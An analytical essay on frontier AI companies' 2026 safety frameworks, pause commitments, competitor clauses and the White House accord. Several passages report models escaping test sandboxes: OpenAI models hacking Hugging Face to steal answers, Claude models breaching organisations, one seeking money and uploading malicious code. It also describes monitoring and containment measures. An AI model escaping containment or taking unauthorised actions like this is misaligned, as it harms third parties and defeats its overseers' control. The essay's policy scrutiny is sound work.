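The other new instrument is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers public models and the riskiest internal ones, and must explain whether the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, argues that unknown and severe misalignment (a model secretly pursuing harmful goals) is very unlikely, then lists ways in which that conclusion could be wrong. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals' models already pose similar dangers, the report needs approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the directors. Outside review is required only if a report covers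 a model past the research-automation threshold and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that a reader could not properly judge its conclusions.

What remains of the promise to pause is in an appendix, which covers three situations. In the first, Anthropic has built or is about to build a model past the research-automation threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make that argument. It will then match or exceed their precautions, as best it can judge them, and delay for as long as that takes. In the third, a single competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that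 Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make "a significant effort" to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The appendix leaves out the case where rivals are close behind and careless, which is when competitive pressure is strongest. Anthropic still promises to pause when it is far enough ahead to do so, or when everyone else is being careful too. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and allow itself to lower them if others did not keep up, but now it starts with weaker ones and raises them if others do.

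Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February. In version 3.1, in April, it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover, and said this had been true all along. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest known version, took effect on 8 July 2026. It narrowed the research-automation threshold so that AI tools that only keep progress from slowing down do not count, however much they contribute.

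### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

Anthropic argued that the public is exposed to every developer's models, so what matters is the total risk, which no company controls. If one company pauses to build safeguards while the others continue with weak ones, the public benefits somewhat because one dangerous model arrives later. But the race continues, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused also loses its frontier models, which it needs for safety research, and some of its influence over law and industry practice. These losses may outweigh the benefit. Anthropic concluded that it should not make an unconditional promise to pause, because that would require a careful company to pause even when the losses outweighed the benefit.

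When the new version came out, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models, and that commitments by one company made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

Anthropic also gave practical reasons. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Quick biology tests proved little either way, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive and finished only after stronger models had appeared. The federal government was more interested in competitiveness than safety. Some future requirements might also be impossible for one company to meet alone. RAND, a research institute, has described a level of security that would stop the most capable states from stealing model weights, and considers it "currently not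 possible" without help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to pass easily, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, emphasized another problem. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold means a ruinous pause, staff have a strong motive to find that it has not. Without that penalty, they can be more honest about the danger.

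### Would anyone have followed?

Whether a lone pause makes the world safer depends on whether it stays a lone pause. Take some invented figures. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 20 percent if Anthropic carries on, 25 percent if it pauses and nobody follows, and 10 percent if its pause leads other companies or governments to slow down as well. If *q* is the chance that others follow, pausing is safer when

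10*q* + 25(1 − *q*) < 20,

which means when *q* is greater than one third. Anthropic's argument is sound if *q* is close to zero. Williams and Freund thought a pause might have had more effect than that. It would have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously, and could have "galvanized action" on the collective problem. A Risk Report that admits to unacceptable risk and justifies release anyway would not, in their view, get the same reaction.

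Anthropic's own record is some evidence that rivals follow, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published frameworks like its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies soon take an interest in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". But publishing a framework demands far less of a company than halting a training run, so copying the first does not show that rivals would have copied the second. Nobody can now know whether they would have, because Anthropic withdrew the promise before keeping it required a large sacrifice.

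Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen", but considered it likely enough to prepare for. A company that changes a rule early can explain its reasons calmly, without appearing to yield to temptation in the middle of a crisis. But the purpose of a binding promise is to settle the matter before the temptation comes, and dropping the promise because the temptation will probably be hard to resist defeats that purpose.

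Rivals copied Anthropic's policy, and they may also copy its retreat. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like Risk Reports in return. They also reported that some people had lost trust in Anthropic's commitments, and thought it reasonable to be less confident that it would keep its new ones. The withdrawal may also reduce trust in other companies' pledges, because if the developer best known for safety gives up a promise under competition, there is less reason to believe a similar promise from a company that cares less about safety.

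Defenders of the change say that the old promise was already worth little. Williams and Freund were less troubled than other critics partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. In their view it had three options. It could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise on paper and later invoked the exception, which would have given it a motive to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could withdraw the promise, as it did. They preferred the last option because they thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow. This is a persuasive argument that withdrawing the promise in 2026 was more honest than keeping it, but it also implies that the 2023 promise was misleading to anyone who relied on it.

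A commenter on LessWrong offered another defense. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that things go well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if someone else does. Then stopping alone would be a mistake, even though a 20 percent chance of disaster is appalling. This argument is weak because Anthropic's rivals keep racing if it continues, and its presence makes them hurry. Amodei concedes in his essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field", so Anthropic helps create some of the risk that a lone pause would supposedly leave untouched.

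The estimate of 80 percent also depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that the company looks great to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he complained that Amodei asserts the hopeful view more than he argues for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, takes the grim view. He thinks that getting the risk very low needs many years of slowdown and, since America's lead over China is much shorter, probably an international deal too. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that America is serious, then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume, as slowly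 as possible without losing. Like Anthropic, Lifland would not pause unconditionally, but he disagrees with the company about whether to try a pause first.

If only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic believes, then it should push hard for laws that bind everyone. Williams and Freund thought in March that its efforts fell short of what this reasoning required. Anthropic has done more since. In June, in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it asked for the government to have the power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Mowshowitz judged that a draft Anthropic bill, which leaked in the autumn, was not clearly better than passing nothing because it would have overridden so much state law. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that by the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal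 law should mainly set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas.

### Restraint without a promise

Anthropic has held back several times since it withdrew the promise. In April 2026 it kept a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. It gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first. Amodei wrote in June that the model had shown frontier AI could disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

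The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction, because none of its thresholds concerns hacking. Williams and Freund had noted that Anthropic removed the policy's references to cyber operations in version 3.0, and cyber operations had never been a formal category before then. The old promise would therefore not have required the restriction either. Anthropic did give up about two months of general sales of its best model. But it was ahead at the time, when a company loses least by holding back, and telling the world that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises it.

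Anthropic then paused in circumstances closer to those of 2023. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its own models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Since both companies were reacting to their own accidents, the pauses are weak evidence that either would pause because the other did. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Fortune that the world needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

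In November Anthropic concluded that it had reached the last threshold in its table, for automated AI research. It told investors in a stock market filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It did not think that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold by itself. Five days before the filing, METR had published two assessments, having seen confidential data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. AP (2026) summarized METR's finding on speed as Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year before.

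In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate worry, and even a cautious reader might not want the details published. But competition now limits how far outsiders can check the disclosures that Anthropic offered in place of its promise to pause.

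The appendix required little of Anthropic when it reached the threshold. Anthropic must delay if no competitor will soon have such a model, but Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". It must also delay to match its rivals if all of them are demonstrably careful, and strong evidence of that would be hard to find. Anthropic still put off the main stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided that they would need better alignment and security than it had. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduces the passage of the 30 November essay in which Amodei announced the delay. He said that no incident had prompted it.

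That is nearly what the 2023 promise would have required. Anthropic judged that its safeguards lagged behind its next model and stopped until they could catch up, while its rivals were free to continue. But Anthropic now chooses the standard and the length of the delay, and it would not have broken its word by going ahead. One reader of the LessWrong post asked how anyone could know whether the delay was real, since the company might be using the time for a later stage of training on models it had already begun. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

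Alongside the delay, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into making better models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. CNN reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

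In the months before the announcement, several safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Days before the announcement, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The company's shares nevertheless rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. The rise may have had little to do with the delay, since the shares had been listed for less than two weeks and there were rumors that weekend of a breakthrough in codebreaking, but the six-week delay evidently did not push the price down. Anthropic says it will extend the delay in January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

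## Safety frameworks with exceptions for a rival's release

Ten months before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might lower its safeguards if another developer released a risky model without comparable ones. A competitor clause like this lets a company be open about the limits of its promise and set conditions in advance for relaxing its requirements. But the promise then doesn't hold under competitive pressure, which self-binding is meant to withstand.

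### The clause in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in 2023, and version 2 took effect on 15 April 2025. It covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. For each ability, OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it could open an unprecedented new route to such harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it needs them during development as well.

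The competitor clause is headed "Marginal risk". It applies if another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, so a rival's carelessness about biology would not excuse weaker protection against hacking. It set itself four conditions:

- It must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this.
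- It must judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to back this up.

OpenAI makes all of these judgments itself. A group of its leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

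OpenAI's exception applies when a rival releases a model with weaker safeguards. If a competitor released a better model with equally strong safeguards, OpenAI would have to keep its own however many customers it lost, so on paper the clause is narrower than a general exception for competition. It may be hard to apply honestly, because although OpenAI can attack a rival's public model to see how easily its filters fail, it would benefit from judging that rival careless.

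OpenAI justifies the clause by arguing that a rival's careless release raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If ChatGPT refuses to help someone make a weapon and another chatbot agrees, the refusal accomplishes little. OpenAI said it would stay more protective than the rival "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. In its ordinary review of whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, the Safety Advisory Group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. OpenAI did not commit to publicly acknowledging the effect of this factor. It could therefore conclude that weaker safeguards were sufficient because a rival's were weaker still, without announcing any adjustment.

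Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework had singled out the clause. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, argued more broadly that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work. If that is right, the clause further weakens a standard that was already loose.

### How Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI treat rivals

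Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) includes other companies' models as a factor in ordinary release decisions, rather than in a separate clause with conditions. When a model reaches a threshold for misuse, staff consider how well its safeguards work, how widely Google will release it, and what other public models can do. If those models are similarly capable and have few protections, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

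Google takes a similar approach to the theft of model weights. It recommends a level of security for each threshold but may accept less, for example if its measures "match or exceed" those protecting similar models. Google may therefore only have to match a careless rival, while OpenAI would have to do better. Google also does not promise to tell the public when a rival's conduct has influenced a decision. It justifies the exception by saying that its security recommendations are "of limited social utility" unless the whole industry follows them. That is probably true of theft, since a thief can choose the least protected company.

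If the risk is that a model might escape human control or greatly accelerate AI research, Google does not consider other companies' safeguards when deciding whether its own are adequate for release. This makes sense, because a rival's uncontrolled model does not make Google's any safer. However, the weaker security standard still applies to these risks.

Google does not identify the "appropriate governance function" that decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judged the April update an improvement overall but called its new governance section "thin".

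Meta has no competitor clause, but its original framework, from February 2025, could have had the same effect. Its thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and a model would hardly be unique once a rival had released an equally capable one. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it on 7 April 2026, mainly asks whether a model could "substantially contribute", meaning that it would be a material factor. Meta now compares a model with what people could do without general-purpose AI, so a rival's chatbot does not count as a tool that attackers already had. "Uniquely enable" remains in one of the two tests for the highest tier, which Meta also calls Critical.

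xAI's framework of 30 June 2026 has no exception for rivals in its rules for accepting risk. The company "will only proceed" with a model if it determines that the risks are acceptable. But those rules contain no test score or other fixed limit, so xAI could take a rival's behavior into account without needing an exception.

OpenAI has published no known successor to its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. It has added a separate document for regulators that explains how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice for AI. When it announced that document, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation".

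### One careless release under four frameworks

Suppose a developer releases a model that can guide a biology graduate through making a known virus, and its filters stop only 30 percent of such requests. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each have an unreleased model with the same ability. Each had planned filters that stop 95 percent. The frameworks then allow the following:

| Company | Requirement before the rival's release | Effect of the rival's release | Must it announce a change? |
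|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sufficiently minimize the risk | May require weaker biological safeguards, if they remain better than the rival's and overall risk does not rise meaningfully | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level and support this with a safety case | May treat the rival's weak filters as a reason that its own release adds little risk | No |
| Meta | Reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" | None stated | – |
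| xAI | Determine that the risk is acceptable | None stated, but xAI decides what is acceptable | – |

OpenAI's condition about overall risk can be strict or almost empty, depending on how attackers behave. Suppose each attacker makes one attempt with each available model, and the attempts succeed or fail independently. With only the rival's model available, an attacker gets help 70 percent of the time. If OpenAI adds a model with 95 percent filters, the chance of getting help from at least one model is

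1 − 0.30 × 0.95 = 71.5 percent.

If OpenAI cuts its filters to 60 percent, the chance rises to 82 percent. That is a meaningful increase, so the clause would not permit the cut.

An attacker who keeps trying will almost always get help from the rival's model, because filters that stop 30 percent of requests will stop five in a row only about once in 400 times. If attackers persist, OpenAI's model adds almost nothing to the risk, however weak its filters, and the clause would let OpenAI weaken them until they stop just over 30 percent of requests. Serious attackers probably are persistent, which supports OpenAI's case. But its model might also reach people who would never have found the rival's, or give answers that are easier for a novice to follow.

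If the rival repairs its filters a month later, OpenAI's weakened model would become the easiest one to misuse. OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's, so it would have to strengthen them again, but the clause sets no deadline. The argument for relaxing safeguards is stronger if the rival has published its model weights, because the rival cannot take them back.

If every company used OpenAI's wording, the most careless developer would set the minimum for the others, and each could lower its filters to just above that developer's 30 percent. If the rule only required them to match that developer, as Google's does for security, they could all end up at 30 percent.

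Meta appears strictest in the table because its requirement does not change. But its framework illustrates what that requirement might mean with a test of whether models refuse biology requests that could help someone make a weapon. Meta would want safe responses to at least 80 percent of these requests, and to 40 percent when users try typical tricks to get around the safeguards. It says it may ask for more from a more dangerous model. Test scores and invented filter rates are not directly comparable, but 40 percent is not far above the careless rival's rate. A company with a modest standard and no exception may therefore be less careful than one with a high standard and an exception.

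If OpenAI used its clause to release a model whose remaining risk it considered intolerable, it would break the Seoul pledge, which has no such exception. OpenAI would more likely call the risk tolerable because the rival's model had already made the danger much worse. Outsiders would find that hard to refute, since each company sets its own limits under the pledge.

### The review of July 2026

On 7 July 2026 the radio program *Here & Now* covered an outside review of the leading AI companies. According to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the review found that companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols". The review was probably the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which came out that month and which Axios reported under a similar headline.

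The index grades companies' safety practices in general, so it is a good way to compare companies, but it doesn't count the promises they have weakened. The frameworks themselves are better evidence on that point, and that evidence is more mixed.

Meta's change log includes both looser and stricter revisions. For a Critical model, the instruction "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", and for a High model "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". The new wording is weaker, but a company following either version would stop developing a Critical model in the same cases. The 2025 version told Meta to stop if it could not mitigate the risk, and the 2026 version lets Meta continue only if it has tested safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower. The 2026 version does, however, start from the assumption that work will continue. Meta also lowered the level of danger at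 which safeguards become necessary, added loss of human control as a category of risk, and promised reports on the risks of its internal models to relevant authorities "as appropriate".

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new framework "more rigorous". That is a fair description of the thresholds but not of the instructions attached to them.

Google DeepMind's April revision mostly tightened its framework. It added a lower tier of thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe, and it raised the recommended security for dangerous models to include protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. xAI loosened its framework. In August 2025, it had set a limit on how often Grok could answer restricted questions about biology and chemistry. In the June 2026 framework's section on biological and chemical weapons, xAI says only that it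 "may utilize" tests to measure its models, and it sets no score that would stop a release.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause was the largest retreat of the period, but the company announced it and argued for it at length, so "quietly" better describes xAI's revision. The review's general finding is therefore right about some companies, but not all the frameworks were getting weaker.

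### OpenAI slows down for Astra

OpenAI's framework had its hardest test so far on 6 August 2026, a month after the review, when OpenAI concluded from internal tests that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under the framework, a model is Critical for hacking if, without a person guiding each step, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

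If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified them in the framework. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level, and on 18 August 2026 it still said that it "will evolve" the framework.

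Some press accounts suggested that OpenAI rated Astra as Critical and then stopped training. OpenAI's own documents give a different order of events:

- OpenAI's two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had not taken part in the break-in.
- On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring all the work in which Astra could act on its own.
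- On 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was on hold.
- On 28 August it restarted that run, which was for future versions of Astra.
- On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it formally rated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

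OpenAI restarted the large run four days before it gave Astra a Critical rating. It never announced a complete halt, and it continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. Whether that met the framework depends on when the duty to halt began. On 7 August OpenAI had only a suspicion, and for a model that it expects to become Critical, the framework calls for extra safeguards during development, not a halt. By the time the rating was official, OpenAI had decided that the safeguards were good enough, so the duty to halt never applied while OpenAI considered them inadequate.

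OpenAI could reasonably argue that this is how a good rule should work, because it acted on a suspicion instead of waiting for proof. But OpenAI wrote the standard for a Critical model while preparing one for sale, and it described the safeguards such a model needs in the same post where it declared that Astra had them.

OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The system that monitors its models as they work used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work itself. If the system found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to stop the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

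OpenAI also reported test results for the finished safeguards. In tests that included attempts to get around them, Astra refused 91.5 percent of hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one request in twelve for other layers of protection to catch. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking exercises and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. Both models ran without their usual safeguards in this test, so the results measure the models' inclinations, not what customers would have seen.

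OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It also warned that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, possibly including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI thus went beyond publishing a safety document and accepted a worse product for paying customers. Later that month, it held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

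OpenAI did not invoke the competitor clause in any of its three posts about Astra. Doing so would have been hard to justify, since Anthropic had released its comparable model in June with safeguards against misuse. The episode therefore shows that OpenAI would delay a model while a careful rival was ahead of it in the market, but not what it would do if the rival were careless. The break-in also makes it hard to tell how much of OpenAI's caution came from the framework, since its models had just attacked another company and it had strong reasons to slow down anyway.

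### Warnings before the break-in

On 29 September *The New York Times* published a less favorable account of OpenAI's conduct. According to the summary in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the company's executives had "brushed aside internal safety warnings" months before its models began hacking outside systems.

The report is consistent with the August slowdown because it covers an earlier period. If the report is right, OpenAI's leaders overrode or neglected concerns while the danger was hypothetical and became cautious once it was real. The framework alone does not deserve credit for the slowdown, but OpenAI lost too much by the delay for it to be dismissed as public relations.

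OpenAI's own account supports the criticism in one respect. On 18 August the company acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all the training and testing in which models could use tools, because it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. On 1 September it added that, according to later tests, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI already had protections that would probably have worked, but had not applied them to the research in which the accident happened.

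That failure did not depend on a rival's release, and the competitor clause played no part in it. OpenAI promised to announce if it lowered its safeguards because of a competitor, but the framework does not require it to disclose that executives have set aside a warning from staff. Employees may report suspected violations internally, and OpenAI promised to investigate these reports.

Basu also reported that Altman had said OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

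## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the day *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had set aside safety warnings, six American companies signed a joint safety pledge at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia promised to put controls on their models, hire outside auditors and have their boards oversee the work. A joint pledge is meant to prevent the carelessness among rivals that a competitor clause responds to. The companies had a new reason to sign one, because several of them had lost control of models during their own tests that summer.

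### Models that broke out of their tests

The break-in at Hugging Face began as an OpenAI test of its models' hacking skill. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. It had removed their guardrails and confined them to a sandbox, a sealed environment with no route to the internet. In one test, the models looked for existing solutions instead of working one out. Without being told to, they escaped the sandbox and hacked into Hugging Face, where people share AI models and tools, to steal the answers.

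Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed days later that its models were responsible. The models had been loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realized, and had also broken into other companies.

Anthropic then checked whether the same thing had happened to it. It found that Claude models had hacked into three organizations from supposedly sealed environments, as early as April. One model had tried to access money without permission and uploaded malicious code to a software repository. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that by the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases and Meta had disclosed one incident. *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, an AFP explainer in New Vision (2026), also named Google and reported that government agencies were among the victims.

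The damage seems to have been limited. But the incidents happened inside the companies during testing, and most earlier pledges focus on what a company does before it releases a model to the public.

### A government review that the public could not read

On 2 June, Trump had already signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for early government access to frontier models. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), saw the framework as a continuation of the 2023 testing promises, now directed at cybersecurity and national security.

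On 4 August officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. It describes how the government will vet frontier models before release. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so only a select group of companies would know the details.

Publishing the government's hacking tests might help attackers. That would justify withholding the tests, but hardly the rules about which models the government reviews, how long it has, and what happens if it finds something alarming. Without those rules, nobody outside the group can tell whether a company has kept to the framework. Schelling's condition for staking a reputation is that the audience knows both the promise and the outcome, and here it knows neither. On 9 September, in Americans for Responsible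 Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition praised the administration's aims but objected to a confidential process and asked Trump to publish the document.

### Offers to slow down if others did

In September, Amodei, Altman and Musk each called for the industry to slow down, and each tied that call to others doing the same. Many of the executives who came to the White House on 29 September had called for a slowdown after the incidents, according to PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026).

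A company can easily make this kind of offer sincerely, but acting on it is hard. Suppose three companies would each delay their next model by six months if the other two did. All three want the delay, but none starts it because each is waiting for proof that the others will too. Somebody has to set a common date and check that everyone has stopped.

More than a thousand employees of frontier developers had made this argument on 28 July, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that some companies might be close to fully automating AI research, after which models could improve too fast for people to oversee. They acknowledged that no company or country could easily hold back alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing down together. These tools would have to include ways to verify that others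 had slowed too.

The White House meeting was an obvious chance to take up these offers, but Trump had publicly ruled that out that morning, when he promised never to "stifle" the technology and rejected calls for guardrails. The text the companies signed contains nothing about the pace of development.

Altman told CNBC the same day that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". OpenAI had chosen that restraint unilaterally, so its rivals gave up nothing in return.

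### What the six companies signed

Zuckerberg pitched the idea for the accord at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before and then drafted the text, according to reports collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Semafor traced the idea to a conversation involving him (Gold, 2026, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*). In a newspaper article that summer, he had argued for optimism about AI and against the notion that only an extreme concentration of power could make it safe. Given those views, he was unlikely to include a slowdown in the accord.

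The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to use its public name, runs to fewer than 400 words. "Super intelligence" here just means AI, which Trump had decided to rename. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the text almost in full. Each company promised four layers of controls and audits:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that ensure models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways".
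- An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

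The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. In their last paragraph, they write that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and they commit to the steps whether or not that happens.

OpenAI's problems over the summer are a fair test of how much the layers could do. The first layer covers training as well as deployment, so its controls might have raised an alarm sooner when OpenAI's models escaped during testing. An internal team should find a monitoring gap as large as the one OpenAI admitted to in August, and an outside auditor might catch it if the team didn't. The fourth layer addresses the warnings that executives reportedly brushed aside. If the staff who run the controls report to independent directors, the directors can hear such warnings even when executives dismiss them.

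All of this depends on the company giving its auditor enough access. When METR assessed Anthropic in the autumn, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The signatories did not agree on what an auditor may see, and each company chooses and presumably pays its own. In an article summarized by the Center for AI Safety, Gabriel Weil showed that private organizations paid by developers to verify their safety practices have an incentive to grade leniently. He suggested mandatory insurance as an alternative. An insurer has less reason to be lenient than an auditor hoping to keep a client, because it has to pay for accidents at companies it misjudges.

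### What the accord leaves out

The accord has no capability thresholds. For instance, a company must monitor its models for help with biological weapons, but the text does not specify how much help would be too much. The accord also does not require a company to halt anything. If an auditor reported that the controls on a new model had failed, the company would have to fix the failure but could keep training and selling the model in the meantime.

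All six signatories had already promised in the Seoul commitments to halt if they could not keep a model's risk within their own limits. The accord neither repeats nor cancels that promise. It does require each company to have an outside auditor, whereas in Seoul they agreed only to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all".

The signatories set no penalties either. "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked AFP. He thought the audit was the document's strongest measure but pointed out that audits would not stop incidents like those of the summer. The Frontier Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would go much further by letting the government suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

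The companies wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence, but the auditors report to the board, and the accord does not require the board to publish the results or share them with anyone else. The government has no role in the audits. Officials may see a model before release under the August framework, which is secret. The accord itself is public, but neither arrangement makes the results public.

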